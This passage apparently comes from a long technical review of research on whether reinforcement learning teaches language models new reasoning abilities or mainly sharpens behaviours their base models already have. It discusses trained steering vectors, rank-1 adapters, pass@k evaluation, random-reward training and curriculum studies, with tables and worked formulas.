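| Vector at the last layer | 29.4% | 14.7% |
| Vector at the second-to-last layer | 36.9% | 20.1% |
| Vector at the best single layer | 40.1% | 24.7% |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9% | 25.8% |
| Full training | 43.8% | 26.4% |

In Qwen, vectors at all layers recovered 97% of the gain from full training. Most single vectors recovered a large part of it, but none matched the full set. Under greedy decoding, however, several matched it, and the best one scored 43.9%, compared with 42.6% for vectors at all layers. Sinii and colleagues infer that training a single vector finds the right mechanism but can't concentrate the model's predictions enough for reliable sampling.

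As the second row of the table shows, switching the untrained model to greedy decoding provides about a third of the gain from full training in Qwen and two-thirds in Llama. Much of the gain from reinforcement learning in these experiments may therefore come from making the model choose its most likely token more consistently, which has little to do with learning when to check or plan.

### The first word of the answer

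A vector at the last layer has no later layers to work through, so it acts directly on the scores for the next token. Suppose it adds k_t to the score of token t. Apart from a final rescaling of the activation, the new probability of that token is proportional to

p(t) · e^(k_t)

The vector therefore multiplies the odds between any two tokens by the same factor at every position. In Qwen, it boosts the token "To" most. If it makes "To" ten times more likely relative to everything else, a probability of 20% at the start of an answer rises to 71%, while a probability of 0.01%, as "To" might have in the middle of a sentence, rises to only 0.1%. A constant vector can thus have most of its effect at one position, because the effect depends on the probabilities the model already assigns.

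On 1,000 problems, the steering vector most increased the probability of "To" as the first token. When Sinii and colleagues replaced the vector with "To" at the end of the prompt, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain, with both sampling and greedy decoding. Under greedy decoding, full training raised accuracy from 24.8% to 46.0%, so adding this one word produced about half of that gain.

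The word probably leads into a phrase such as "To solve this problem" and then a worked solution. Dutta and colleagues saw a similar effect when they steered chat models to answer mathematics problems. Choosing how to begin is only weakly a matter of timing, because it happens just once per answer.

The effect is weaker in Llama. Its last-layer vector favours "final" and "Step", but the vector's cosine similarity with the best-matching token is only 0.12, compared with 0.37 for "To" in Qwen. The vector recovers about a fifth of the gain from full training when the model samples, but almost none under greedy decoding (21.6%, against 21.5% without the vector). Adding "Step" to the end of the prompt also helped, and it worked better than the vector under greedy decoding. Sinii and colleagues suggest this is because the vector also disturbs later tokens, whereas the added word appears only once.

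### One layer earlier

A vector at the second-to-last layer does better in both models. It still passes through one more layer, made up of attention and an MLP, a small network that transforms the activation at each position separately. To find out which part matters, the team added the trained vector before attention, between attention and the MLP, or after both.

Adding the vector after both parts worked about as well as a last-layer vector. Adding it just before the MLP kept more than half of its gain in Qwen and about 70% in Llama, so much of its effect seems to come through the MLP. A new vector trained to act just before the MLP did about as well as the original or better, scoring 38.8% in Qwen and 19.9% in Llama.

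The rest of Qwen's gain passed through the values of a single attention head, that is, the content that the head copies from each position. In Llama, no single head accounted for the rest. But the Qwen result does not mean that the vector changed where the head looks. A head's output is a weighted average of the values, with weights a_i that add up to 1. Adding the same vector v to every value therefore changes the output by

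Σ a_i v = v

whatever the weights are. The head just passes on another constant, which the MLP then processes.

Unlike this average, the MLP is nonlinear, so the same vector can have different effects in different contexts. In Qwen, the second-to-last vector promoted "To" at the start, words about procedure such as "calculations" instead of "solution", and line breaks or code comments where the sentence would otherwise have continued. The last two effects are closer to controlling when a behaviour occurs, although they come from individual examples.

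### Transfer between related models

If training finds directions that a model already uses, the trained vectors might also work in a closely related model. Sinii and colleagues tested this with vectors at all layers. The last column of the table shows each model's gain from the other model's vectors as a share of its gain from its own.

| Vectors from | Added to | No vectors | Borrowed | Own | Share of gain |
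|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Its Instruct version | 13.4% | 23.2% | 23.8% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0% | 30.0% | 36.4% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3% | 23.4% | 42.8% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.8% | 34.8% | 38.9% | −34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Its Instruct version, with the base model's prompt format | 3.3% | 17.0% | 21.8% | 74% |
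| Llama-3.1-8B | Its Instruct version, with its usual chat format | 11.8% | 11.7% | 26.1% | −1% |

The −34% exaggerates a small loss, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gains only 3 points from its own vectors and loses 1 point with the borrowed ones. The clearest successes are in models that start with very low scores.

The two Llama rows suggest a reason for this. An unfamiliar prompt format lowered the unsteered Instruct model's accuracy from 11.8% to 3.3%. The borrowed vectors helped a great deal with that format but not at all with the usual one, so they may have taught the model how to respond to a particular prompt more than how to reason. Sinii and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning and other fine-tuning largely preserve the relevant directions. The Qwen results partly support this, but the Llama result shows that such a direction may not be about mathematics.

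### Imitating a model trained by reinforcement learning

A vector trained by reward alone receives little information from each solution. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (September 2026), Cai, Cao and colleagues gave their vectors more information. They first trained a model by reinforcement learning, then fitted constant vectors that made the original model imitate the trained model's predictions. The original models were distilled DeepSeek models and Qwen3 models. These had already learned to reason, so the study concerns what further reinforcement learning adds to them.

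The team steered 16 layers of Qwen3-4B using vectors with 40,960 parameters in total, about a hundred-thousandth as many as the model has. The vectors recovered more than 85% of the gain on most tasks across mathematics, science, programming and instruction following.

The vectors worked much worse when the teacher was not an RL-trained version of the same model, and in some settings training collapsed. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the larger difference between the two models' predictions. Full training, low-rank adapters (which change the weights in a restricted way) and constant vectors did about equally well when the difference was small, but full training did best and constant vectors worst when it was large.

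This resembles the contrast Venhoff and colleagues found between RL-trained and distilled models, but suggests another explanation. Reinforcement learning may keep a model close enough to the original for simple corrections to work, while training on another model's solutions moves it further away. Distillation would then require more complex corrections because the models are further apart, even if it added no new reasoning mechanisms.

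#### Many directions with a similar effect

Cai and colleagues also tested whether each layer has only one effective direction. They trained one set of vectors, then a second set perpendicular to the first, a third perpendicular to both, and so on, and tested each set by itself. On science questions, the distilled 1.5B model scored 67.5% with the first set and 62.0% with the eighth. The drop in accuracy from the first set to later sets was generally smaller in larger models.

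In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by contrast, Sinii and colleagues found that the model was clearly less accurate when steered at two middle layers with vectors perpendicular to the original ones. The results may differ because they steered a single layer using only a reward for training, while Cai and colleagues steered 16 layers using a teacher. Either way, a vector's success doesn't show that it is the direction for reasoning, since a perpendicular one may do nearly as well.

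The effective directions also differ from those along which activations normally vary most. On the science tasks, Cai and colleagues ranked each layer's activation directions by how much the activations varied along them. The top tenth accounted for only 1% to 2% of the steering vectors' squared length, compared with about 10% for a random vector. This supports Venhoff and colleagues' decision not to steer with the directions from their sparse autoencoder.

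#### Timing near the output

Constant vectors worked well in the lower and middle layers but poorly near the output. The later vectors received gradients about as large as those in early layers, so a weak training signal doesn't explain their poor performance. They also had a clear meaning under the logit lens, increasingly favouring words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", while the more effective vectors in earlier layers favoured no obvious set of words.

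A push towards "Wait" at every token is not much use, since a model should reconsider only at some of them. To test whether timing was the problem, Cai and colleagues let the strength of the vector depend on the activation:

h' = h + b · σ(a · h)

The vector b still sets a single direction, while a is a second trained vector and σ turns a · h into a strength between 0 and 1. Accuracy improved at all four late layers tested. A control with the same number of trained values but a constant strength did not produce this improvement, so the benefit came from varying the strength rather than from the extra trained values. The strengths were mostly close to 0 or 1 in late layers but spread over the whole range in earlier layers.

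This is some of the best evidence on timing because it separates the timing of an intervention from its direction. A constant vector added at an early layer passes through many later layers, which can give it different effects at different tokens. Few layers remain near the output, so an intervention there needs its own rule for when to act.

### Adapters that vary with the input

A rank-1 adapter contains such a rule by design. If a and b are its two vectors, it changes the output for an input x by

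b aᵀ x = (a · x) b

A rank-1 adapter also changes the model's activations in a fixed direction, but the strength of the change depends on what the model is processing. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) put one adapter on each of seven matrices in every layer of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 448 in total. They trained the adapters to imitate 1,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, then compared the resulting model with one that had all its weights fine-tuned on the same solutions.

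| Test | Original | Rank-1 adapters | Full fine-tuning | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

This is distillation, so it provides little evidence about reinforcement learning, but it makes the sharp distinction between the two harder to defend. If distillation always had to install substantial new mechanisms, a change with less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model should not recover so much of distillation's effect. But the change still has several million parameters, far more than a set of constant vectors, and the starting model had already been instruction-tuned. Ward and colleagues also note that training on more solutions might install mechanisms that training on 1,000 does not. DeepSeek's distilled models were trained on about 800,000 examples.

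The adapters' strengths show when each one acts. One was active almost only at the word "Wait", and as a group they responded to mathematical symbols and the language of reasoning more often than the model's ordinary neurons did. The team also tried steering with the adapters' directions, but the results were inconclusive. The vectors had a noticeable effect only at more than 50 times their normal strength, and the model then tended to backtrack. One possible explanation is that these directions are useful only with the timing the adapters provide.

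### Where the timing comes from

The experiments with constant vectors support the claim that the original model already contains most of what it needs. Unlike the hybrid, they use no decisions from a reasoning model, so the frozen network must do all the computation specific to each problem. Image models show a similar pattern. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) used constant vectors to recover 90% to 96% of the gain from reinforcement learning in six image models.

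Sinii and colleagues go further in their 2025 paper, reasoning that the skills must already exist because a steering vector can only amplify features the network already has. They call this a working assumption, and their experiments don't test it. Shih and colleagues found that effective steering vectors could be dozens of times longer than the natural differences between activations. A trained vector might similarly push the later layers into states they would never otherwise reach. The frozen weights would still do the computing, but not necessarily in a way the model had used before or would use after full training.

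These results are harder to reconcile with the idea that reinforcement learning teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has. In the hybrid, the gain depended heavily on the choice of position and category, and steering at random positions lost most or all of it. A constant vector is applied at every position, with no selection of position or category, yet it can come close to matching full training.

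Part of the explanation may be that much of the gain in these experiments doesn't require precise timing. A model can improve by formatting its answer correctly, starting with "To", or choosing its preferred token more consistently. The constant bias vector in the October 2025 hybrid was similarly effective without using any categories.

A constant vector can also alter the timing that is already in the network. Take a simplified neuron in a later layer that reads the activation along a direction w and becomes active above a threshold θ. Adding the vector s changes its output from max(0, w · h − θ) to

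max(0, w · (h + s) − θ) = max(0, w · h − (θ − w · s))

This is the same neuron with a different threshold. If it used to trigger a check when its uncertainty reading passed 5, and w · s is 2, it will now trigger one when the reading passes 3. The vector contains no information about which steps are doubtful, but the model will check more steps. Reinforcement learning would still affect when the model checks its work, but by adjusting a rule the base model already had rather than teaching it a new one.

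That is a weaker version of the claim that reinforcement learning teaches a model when to reason in certain ways, because it attributes much of the "when" as well as the "how" to the base model. It may also apply only to fairly modest training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 80% on MATH-500 after full training with a limit of roughly 4,000 tokens, whereas Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B reached 95.8% in tests by Venhoff and colleagues. Longer training of larger models may produce changes that no constant vector can match.

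The two approaches could be combined to measure how much of the timing comes from the base model. A researcher would train constant vectors by reinforcement learning, add them to the base model, and count the positions where the steered model still disagrees with a fully trained version. If the disagreements disappeared throughout the solutions, including where the trained model checks a result or changes its approach, the base model's timing would need only a small adjustment. If they disappeared mainly at the start of answers, the vectors would have taught the model how to begin but not how to make most of the later decisions.

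## Whether reinforcement learning extends what a base model can solve

The experiments with the hybrid and the trained vectors both modify a base model's computation to test what it can do. The sampling claim is that a base model, given enough attempts, already solves whatever its RL-trained version solves. Testing this claim requires only the two models' answers. Several groups have done so since 2025 and reached conflicting conclusions, partly because they disagree about what it means for a model to be able to solve a problem.

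### Measuring success over many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, its chance of getting at least one correct answer is 28% in 16 independent attempts, 73% in 64 and 99.4% in 256. The problem will therefore almost certainly count as solved at k = 256, even though the model usually gets it wrong.

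Researchers don't know p, so they generate n attempts and count the correct ones, c. The obvious estimate uses c/n in place of p, but *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this is too low on average. Suppose a model is right half the time, so that its true pass@2 is 75%, and a researcher makes two attempts. The obvious estimate is 0%, 75% or 100%, depending on whether none, one or both are correct, and it averages 62.5%. The standard estimator avoids this error:

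pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. In the example, the estimates are 0%, 100% and 100%, which average 75%.

Researchers then average over all the problems in a test, so the curves for two models can cross. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, while the RL-trained model solves one 90% of the time and the other never. The RL-trained model leads 45% to 10% at k = 1, but the base model leads nearly 100% to 50% at k = 256.

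### Base models at large k

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of crossing in many models. On six mathematics tests, they compared base models (Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 at 7B, 14B and 32B) with their RL-trained versions. Both models in each pair received the same prompt, and k went up to 128 or 1,024 depending on the test. The RL-trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

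The lists of solved problems show the same thing. The 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. The RL-trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Results were similar in programming, although the starting model there had already learned to follow instructions. That model solved 23 of about 50 problems, and the RL-trained version solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

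Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tracked its performance during the run. The table shows its scores on 821 held-out competition problems and on MATH-500.

| Training steps | Competition, k = 1 | Competition, k = 256 | MATH-500, k = 1 | MATH-500, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
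| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The first 150 steps produced most of the gain at k = 1 and barely lowered the score at k = 256. On the competition problems, the next 300 steps added 3.2 points at k = 1 but lost 4.4 at k = 256. On MATH-500, the model trained for 150 steps scored slightly higher than the base model even at k = 256, and so did models trained with five other reinforcement learning algorithms. The base model is therefore often, but not always, ahead at large k, and its advantage depends on how long training lasts.

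Part of the loss comes from less varied answers, because training that makes one approach more likely makes others less likely. Increasing the randomness of the RL-trained model's sampling to match the base model's improved its results slightly at large k, but it still fell behind the base model.

The distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, by contrast, stayed well above its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, across the whole curve. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add new reasoning patterns, while current reinforcement learning stays within the base model's limits. The hybrid experiments, which used a very different method, suggest a similar difference.

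Yue and colleagues go further and argue that the RL-trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model. Their evidence is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model, averaged over its tokens. For two AIME problems, the RL-trained model's solutions were about as predictable to the base model as the most predictable of its own. But because perplexity is an average, it can stay low even when a few decisive tokens are very unlikely. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, one token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 raises the perplexity by less than 1%, yet it makes the base model 10,000 times less likely to write that solution than if the token had been certain.

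### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Lucky guesses are a serious risk on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model solved. The base model solved 25 GSM8K problems with an accuracy below 5%, and 24 of them had at least one solution with sound reasoning. On AIME 2024, after the team removed problems that were easy to guess, 5 out of 6 had such a solution, with one further case unclear. The RL-trained model had similar results, with 23 of 25 on GSM8K and 4 of 6 on AIME 2024.

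One of the solutions they publish as correct shows that such checks are difficult. The problem gives the number of people in a town of 900 who own each of four items, and asks how many own all four. Qwen2.5-7B first gets a negative number, which is impossible, and starts again. It then reaches a contradiction, tries another approach and arrives at 73, the right answer. But it adds the four totals to 1,924 instead of 2,024 and later subtracts 805 instead of 905, so the two errors cancel. This may have happened by chance, or the model may have seen the answer during training and worked towards it.

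In the same solution, the base model, without steering, twice rejects a result that cannot be right and changes its approach, but it never writes "Wait". The researchers picked this single solution from 2,048 attempts per problem, so it shows that the model can backtrack but not how often it does.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replaced pass@k with a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both its chain of thought (CoT) and its answer are correct. The formula is the same as for pass@k, except that c is the number of attempts that meet both conditions. There were too many solutions to read, so they used an 8B reasoning model from DeepSeek to judge each one several times.

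One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning alone. With ordinary pass@k, the base model again caught up. With a stricter measure, the RL-trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to k = 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the base model's training data was collected. The advantage was much less clear on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model soon found valid solutions too, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

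This weakens the claim that base models can solve everything their RL-trained versions can, but the result depends on the judge. A judge that rejects solutions with missing steps will penalise a base model for terse writing as well as bad reasoning. Wen and colleagues checked some of the judgements by hand, and they found the same gap when they accepted a solution only if every judgement of it was favourable. They did not measure whether the judge treats the two models' writing styles equally.

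Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward for the final answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions contain sound reasoning, and that sound solutions reach the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.44. Under the formula used for R1-Zero, sound solutions receive an average advantage of +1.46 and flawed ones −0.36, so training favours sound reasoning even though the reasoning itself is never checked. But a flawed solution that reaches the right answer gets the same reward as a sound one. When they repeated the training, a substantial share of the right answers on the easier training questions still came from flawed reasoning.

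Luck makes pass@k overstate what the base model can solve, but a limited number of attempts can also understate it. If a model fails a problem 256 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 1.2% at the usual 95% confidence level, or 2.3% after 128 failures. No finite k can show that an ability is absent. Yet given enough attempts, even a program that picked tokens at random would write a correct solution, as Yue and colleagues point out. A claim that a base model can or cannot solve a problem therefore needs to specify a number of attempts.

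### What the base model brings to training

If reinforcement learning builds on existing behaviours, models that already show them should gain more from it. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

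Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B went through the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%. Before training, Qwen already verified results, backtracked, set subgoals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama. It also did all four more often than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, which rarely backtracked.

Because this correlation could have many causes, the team fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that contained these behaviours before repeating the reinforcement learning. Llama then did as well as Qwen, even when all the example solutions were wrong, as long as they contained the behaviours. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder tokens left Llama at about 30% to 35%, so the benefit did not come from longer answers alone.

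This experiment is good evidence that the starting behaviours matter, but it doesn't support the view that every base model already has them. Llama had to learn them from another model's text, which is a small amount of distillation. When Llama had seen all four behaviours, reinforcement learning then increased verification and backtracking and reduced the other two. The experiment tested only two small models on one game, and longer training might have produced the behaviours in Llama without the examples.

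In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch, so they could trace behaviours further back, to the training text. That text included three sets of solved mathematics problems in recognisable formats, two with solutions in code and one in ordinary prose. The team then applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K and tracked which format the models used.

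In a typical run, the model switched almost entirely to one format during the first pass through the problems, when accuracy on single attempts rose most. Pass@64 fell slightly by the end. Training usually settled on the most accurate format, but not always. One 150M model began with 62% of its answers in one code format and 28% in another, and reinforcement learning moved it to the second. When the researchers doubled the amount of the first format in the pretraining text, reinforcement learning moved the model to the first format instead, although the second was more accurate at the outset, so final accuracy was lower.

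Reinforcement learning can therefore appear to teach a model a new way to solve problems when it is mostly selecting one the model already had. But choosing between code and prose is much simpler than deciding when to check a step, and GSM8K problems are short. Selection was also not the only effect, since a model that had previously been trained on only one format still improved, partly by following that format more consistently.

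Zhao and colleagues kept pass@64 stable by using a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, with little change in single-attempt accuracy. But Yue and colleagues found that adding such a penalty to the training of Qwen2.5-7B lowered pass@128 considerably. The loss of variety evidently depends on the details of training, so it is risky to treat any one pass@k curve as a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

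### Sharper sampling and random rewards

If reinforcement learning mainly makes a base model's better solutions more likely, a different way of sampling might do the same without any training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by drawing whole solutions y from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution p:

p_α(y) ∝ p(y)^α

They used α = 4. Ordinary low-temperature sampling also favours likely text, but it sharpens each next token separately. Suppose a solution can begin in one of two ways. The first has a probability of 60% and leads to six possible solutions, each with a probability of 10% overall. The second has a probability of 40% and leads to a single solution. Sharpening only the first choice with α = 4 raises the first beginning's probability to 84%. Sharpening whole solutions instead gives the second beginning a probability of 98%, because its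 one solution is four times as likely as any of the others.

A model can't calculate this distribution directly, since it would have to consider every possible solution. Karan and Du had the base model write a solution, repeatedly rewrite part of it, and accept or reject each change according to its own probabilities. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% after reinforcement learning. On a programming test, their method was more accurate than the RL-trained model.

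Because the method uses no rewards and no other model, this is strong evidence that the base model already assigns higher probability to good solutions than to bad ones on these problems. However, the method takes several times as much computation per answer, and it provides little evidence about problems where the base model's most likely solutions are wrong.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards given at random, regardless of whether its answers were right. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had whatever ability improved.

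Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote out its reasoning as Python code, and was more accurate when it did. Training with random rewards made it do this more often. The researchers attribute this effect to the algorithm's limit on how far one update can change a token's probability, which in practice favours tokens that were already likely.

The same training did little or nothing for Llama and OLMo models, so a result found only in Qwen may be specific to Qwen. Zhao and colleagues note that Alibaba has not disclosed the synthetic mathematics and code in Qwen's training data, and Wen and colleagues cannot rule out that Qwen2.5-32B has memorised some MATH-500 solutions. Gandhi and colleagues' comparison suggests that Qwen starts with unusually useful habits. These concerns apply to much of the evidence that base models can already reason, including the hybrid results for RL-trained models, all of which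 come from Qwen2.5.

### Problems that become solvable

The case that reinforcement learning adds new abilities rests on problems that a model never solves before training and often solves afterwards. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue that most studies stop training too early to see this. They trained a 1.5B model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model reliably solved some puzzles that the starting model had failed to solve in more than a hundred attempts. On logic puzzles overall, single-attempt accuracy rose by 54.8 points.

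On some tasks, mostly in mathematics, where the starting model was already strong, pass@k at large k stayed the same or fell after ProRL training, as Yue and colleagues would predict. ProRL also started from a distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, so it shows that long training can extend what a distilled model solves, but not whether the same is true of a base model.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, address the problem that a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, only about 15% of groups of 16 attempts will contain a success. In each of three rounds, they sampled up to 256 attempts per training problem to find problems at the edge of the model's ability. They fine-tuned the model on 20 to 43 solutions by a teacher to problems near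 that edge, then applied reinforcement learning to problems within a suitable range of difficulty.

Cai and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with a small number of a teacher's solutions, which raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five starting models and three tests (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500). Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher's solutions are too few to count as full distillation, but Gandhi and colleagues found that a small set of examples can change what later training achieves. Cai and colleagues report no results for the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

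Some of the scores are also hard to believe. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the reasoning model that Wen and colleagues used to judge solutions to AIME problems, scores 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt in this paper and only 16.7% with 256. A short token limit or a strict grader could explain this, in which case some of the improvement may come from finishing within the limit or formatting the answer correctly. Some values also differ between the paper's tables. Until someone repeats the experiment, the 9.8-point improvement is weak evidence that reinforcement learning by itself extends what a base model can solve.

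### From reliable steps to long solutions

Mathematics tests make it difficult to know which skills a model had before training, but artificial tasks give researchers more control. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model invented functions that transform strings, then used reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the output of another. The trained model could combine functions in ways it had not seen, including chains longer than any in training. Reinforcement learning on single functions did not produce this ability, and neither did supervised training on the same combined problems. In this setting, reinforcement learning seems to have added the ability to combine known skills.

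Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, reached a different conclusion about single steps. They used four artificial systems of calculation. In one, modelled on a cipher machine, each letter stands for a number from 0 to 25, and the model adds two sequences of letters position by position, starting again from A after Z. Adding "A, C, Z" and "B, B, C" gives "B, D, B". The team trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models for 100 steps only on single operations, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations.

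Before training, a model failed some problems in all 128 attempts. After training, it solved an average of 22.6% of these problems at least once in eight attempts, and its mean success rate on the ones it solved was about 60%. Success on a whole problem also correlated with the product of the success rates on its steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

If a solution needs M steps and the model gets each one right with probability q, independently, the chance of a complete solution is q^M. A modest improvement in each step can therefore greatly increase that chance.

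| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.24% | About 1 in 29 billion |
| 70% | 17% | 0.08% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |

A model that gets each step right 30% of the time has a 27% chance of solving a five-step problem at least once in 128 attempts, so a researcher who samples that many will usually see no successes. With 1,024 attempts the chance is 92%, so another researcher will usually see at least one. If training raises the per-step success rate to 70%, the model solves the problem about once in six attempts. On a 20-step problem, raising the rate from 30% to 95% takes the model from practically no chance of success to about one success in three attempts.

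The two camps could agree on every number in this table and still disagree about whether training added a new ability. Wang and colleagues define an ability by what a model can produce within a realistic number of attempts, so by their definition it did. Someone who defines an ability by the steps a model can perform would say that training only made existing skills more reliable. The first definition is more useful for predicting what a trained model will do, while the second is closer to the question of what reinforcement learning changes inside the model. That question can't be settled with pass@k alone, because a low score on a long problem could mean either that the model lacks the steps or that it performs them unreliably.

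The experiment also bears on whether reinforcement learning teaches a model when to use a skill or how to carry it out. Each problem states which operations to perform, so the model has little to decide about timing, and it improved mostly at executing each step. If the same happens in ordinary mathematics, the idea that reinforcement learning mainly teaches timing leaves out something important, since a model may know how to do a calculation and still learn to do it correctly more often.

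Most of the starting models had already been instruction-tuned, so they are not base models. The average reward was close to zero when training began, even on single operations, and an answer counted only if it was boxed and matched exactly. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning the answer format. Training also made some skills worse, especially in Llama and Gemma, which sometimes became less reliable at single operations they had mastered as they improved at weaker ones.

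Wang and colleagues' success with single operations seems to conflict with Yuan and colleagues' failure. One possible explanation is that Wang and colleagues' models could already work through an expression step by step and only needed to perform each step more reliably, while Yuan and colleagues' model may not have routinely chained the invented functions together. Training the same models on both tasks would test this.

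### Small open models and frontier systems

The largest model these studies compared before and after reinforcement learning has 32 billion parameters, and most have 8 billion or fewer. Many training runs lasted only a few hundred steps, far fewer than DeepSeek-R1-Zero's. More training could further narrow the range of problems a model can solve, as in Yue and colleagues' run, or enable it to solve new ones, as in ProRL.

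No developer appears to have published a comparable test of a 2026 frontier system against its own base model. Outside researchers generally cannot run one either, because the companies that build the leading closed systems do not release their base models.
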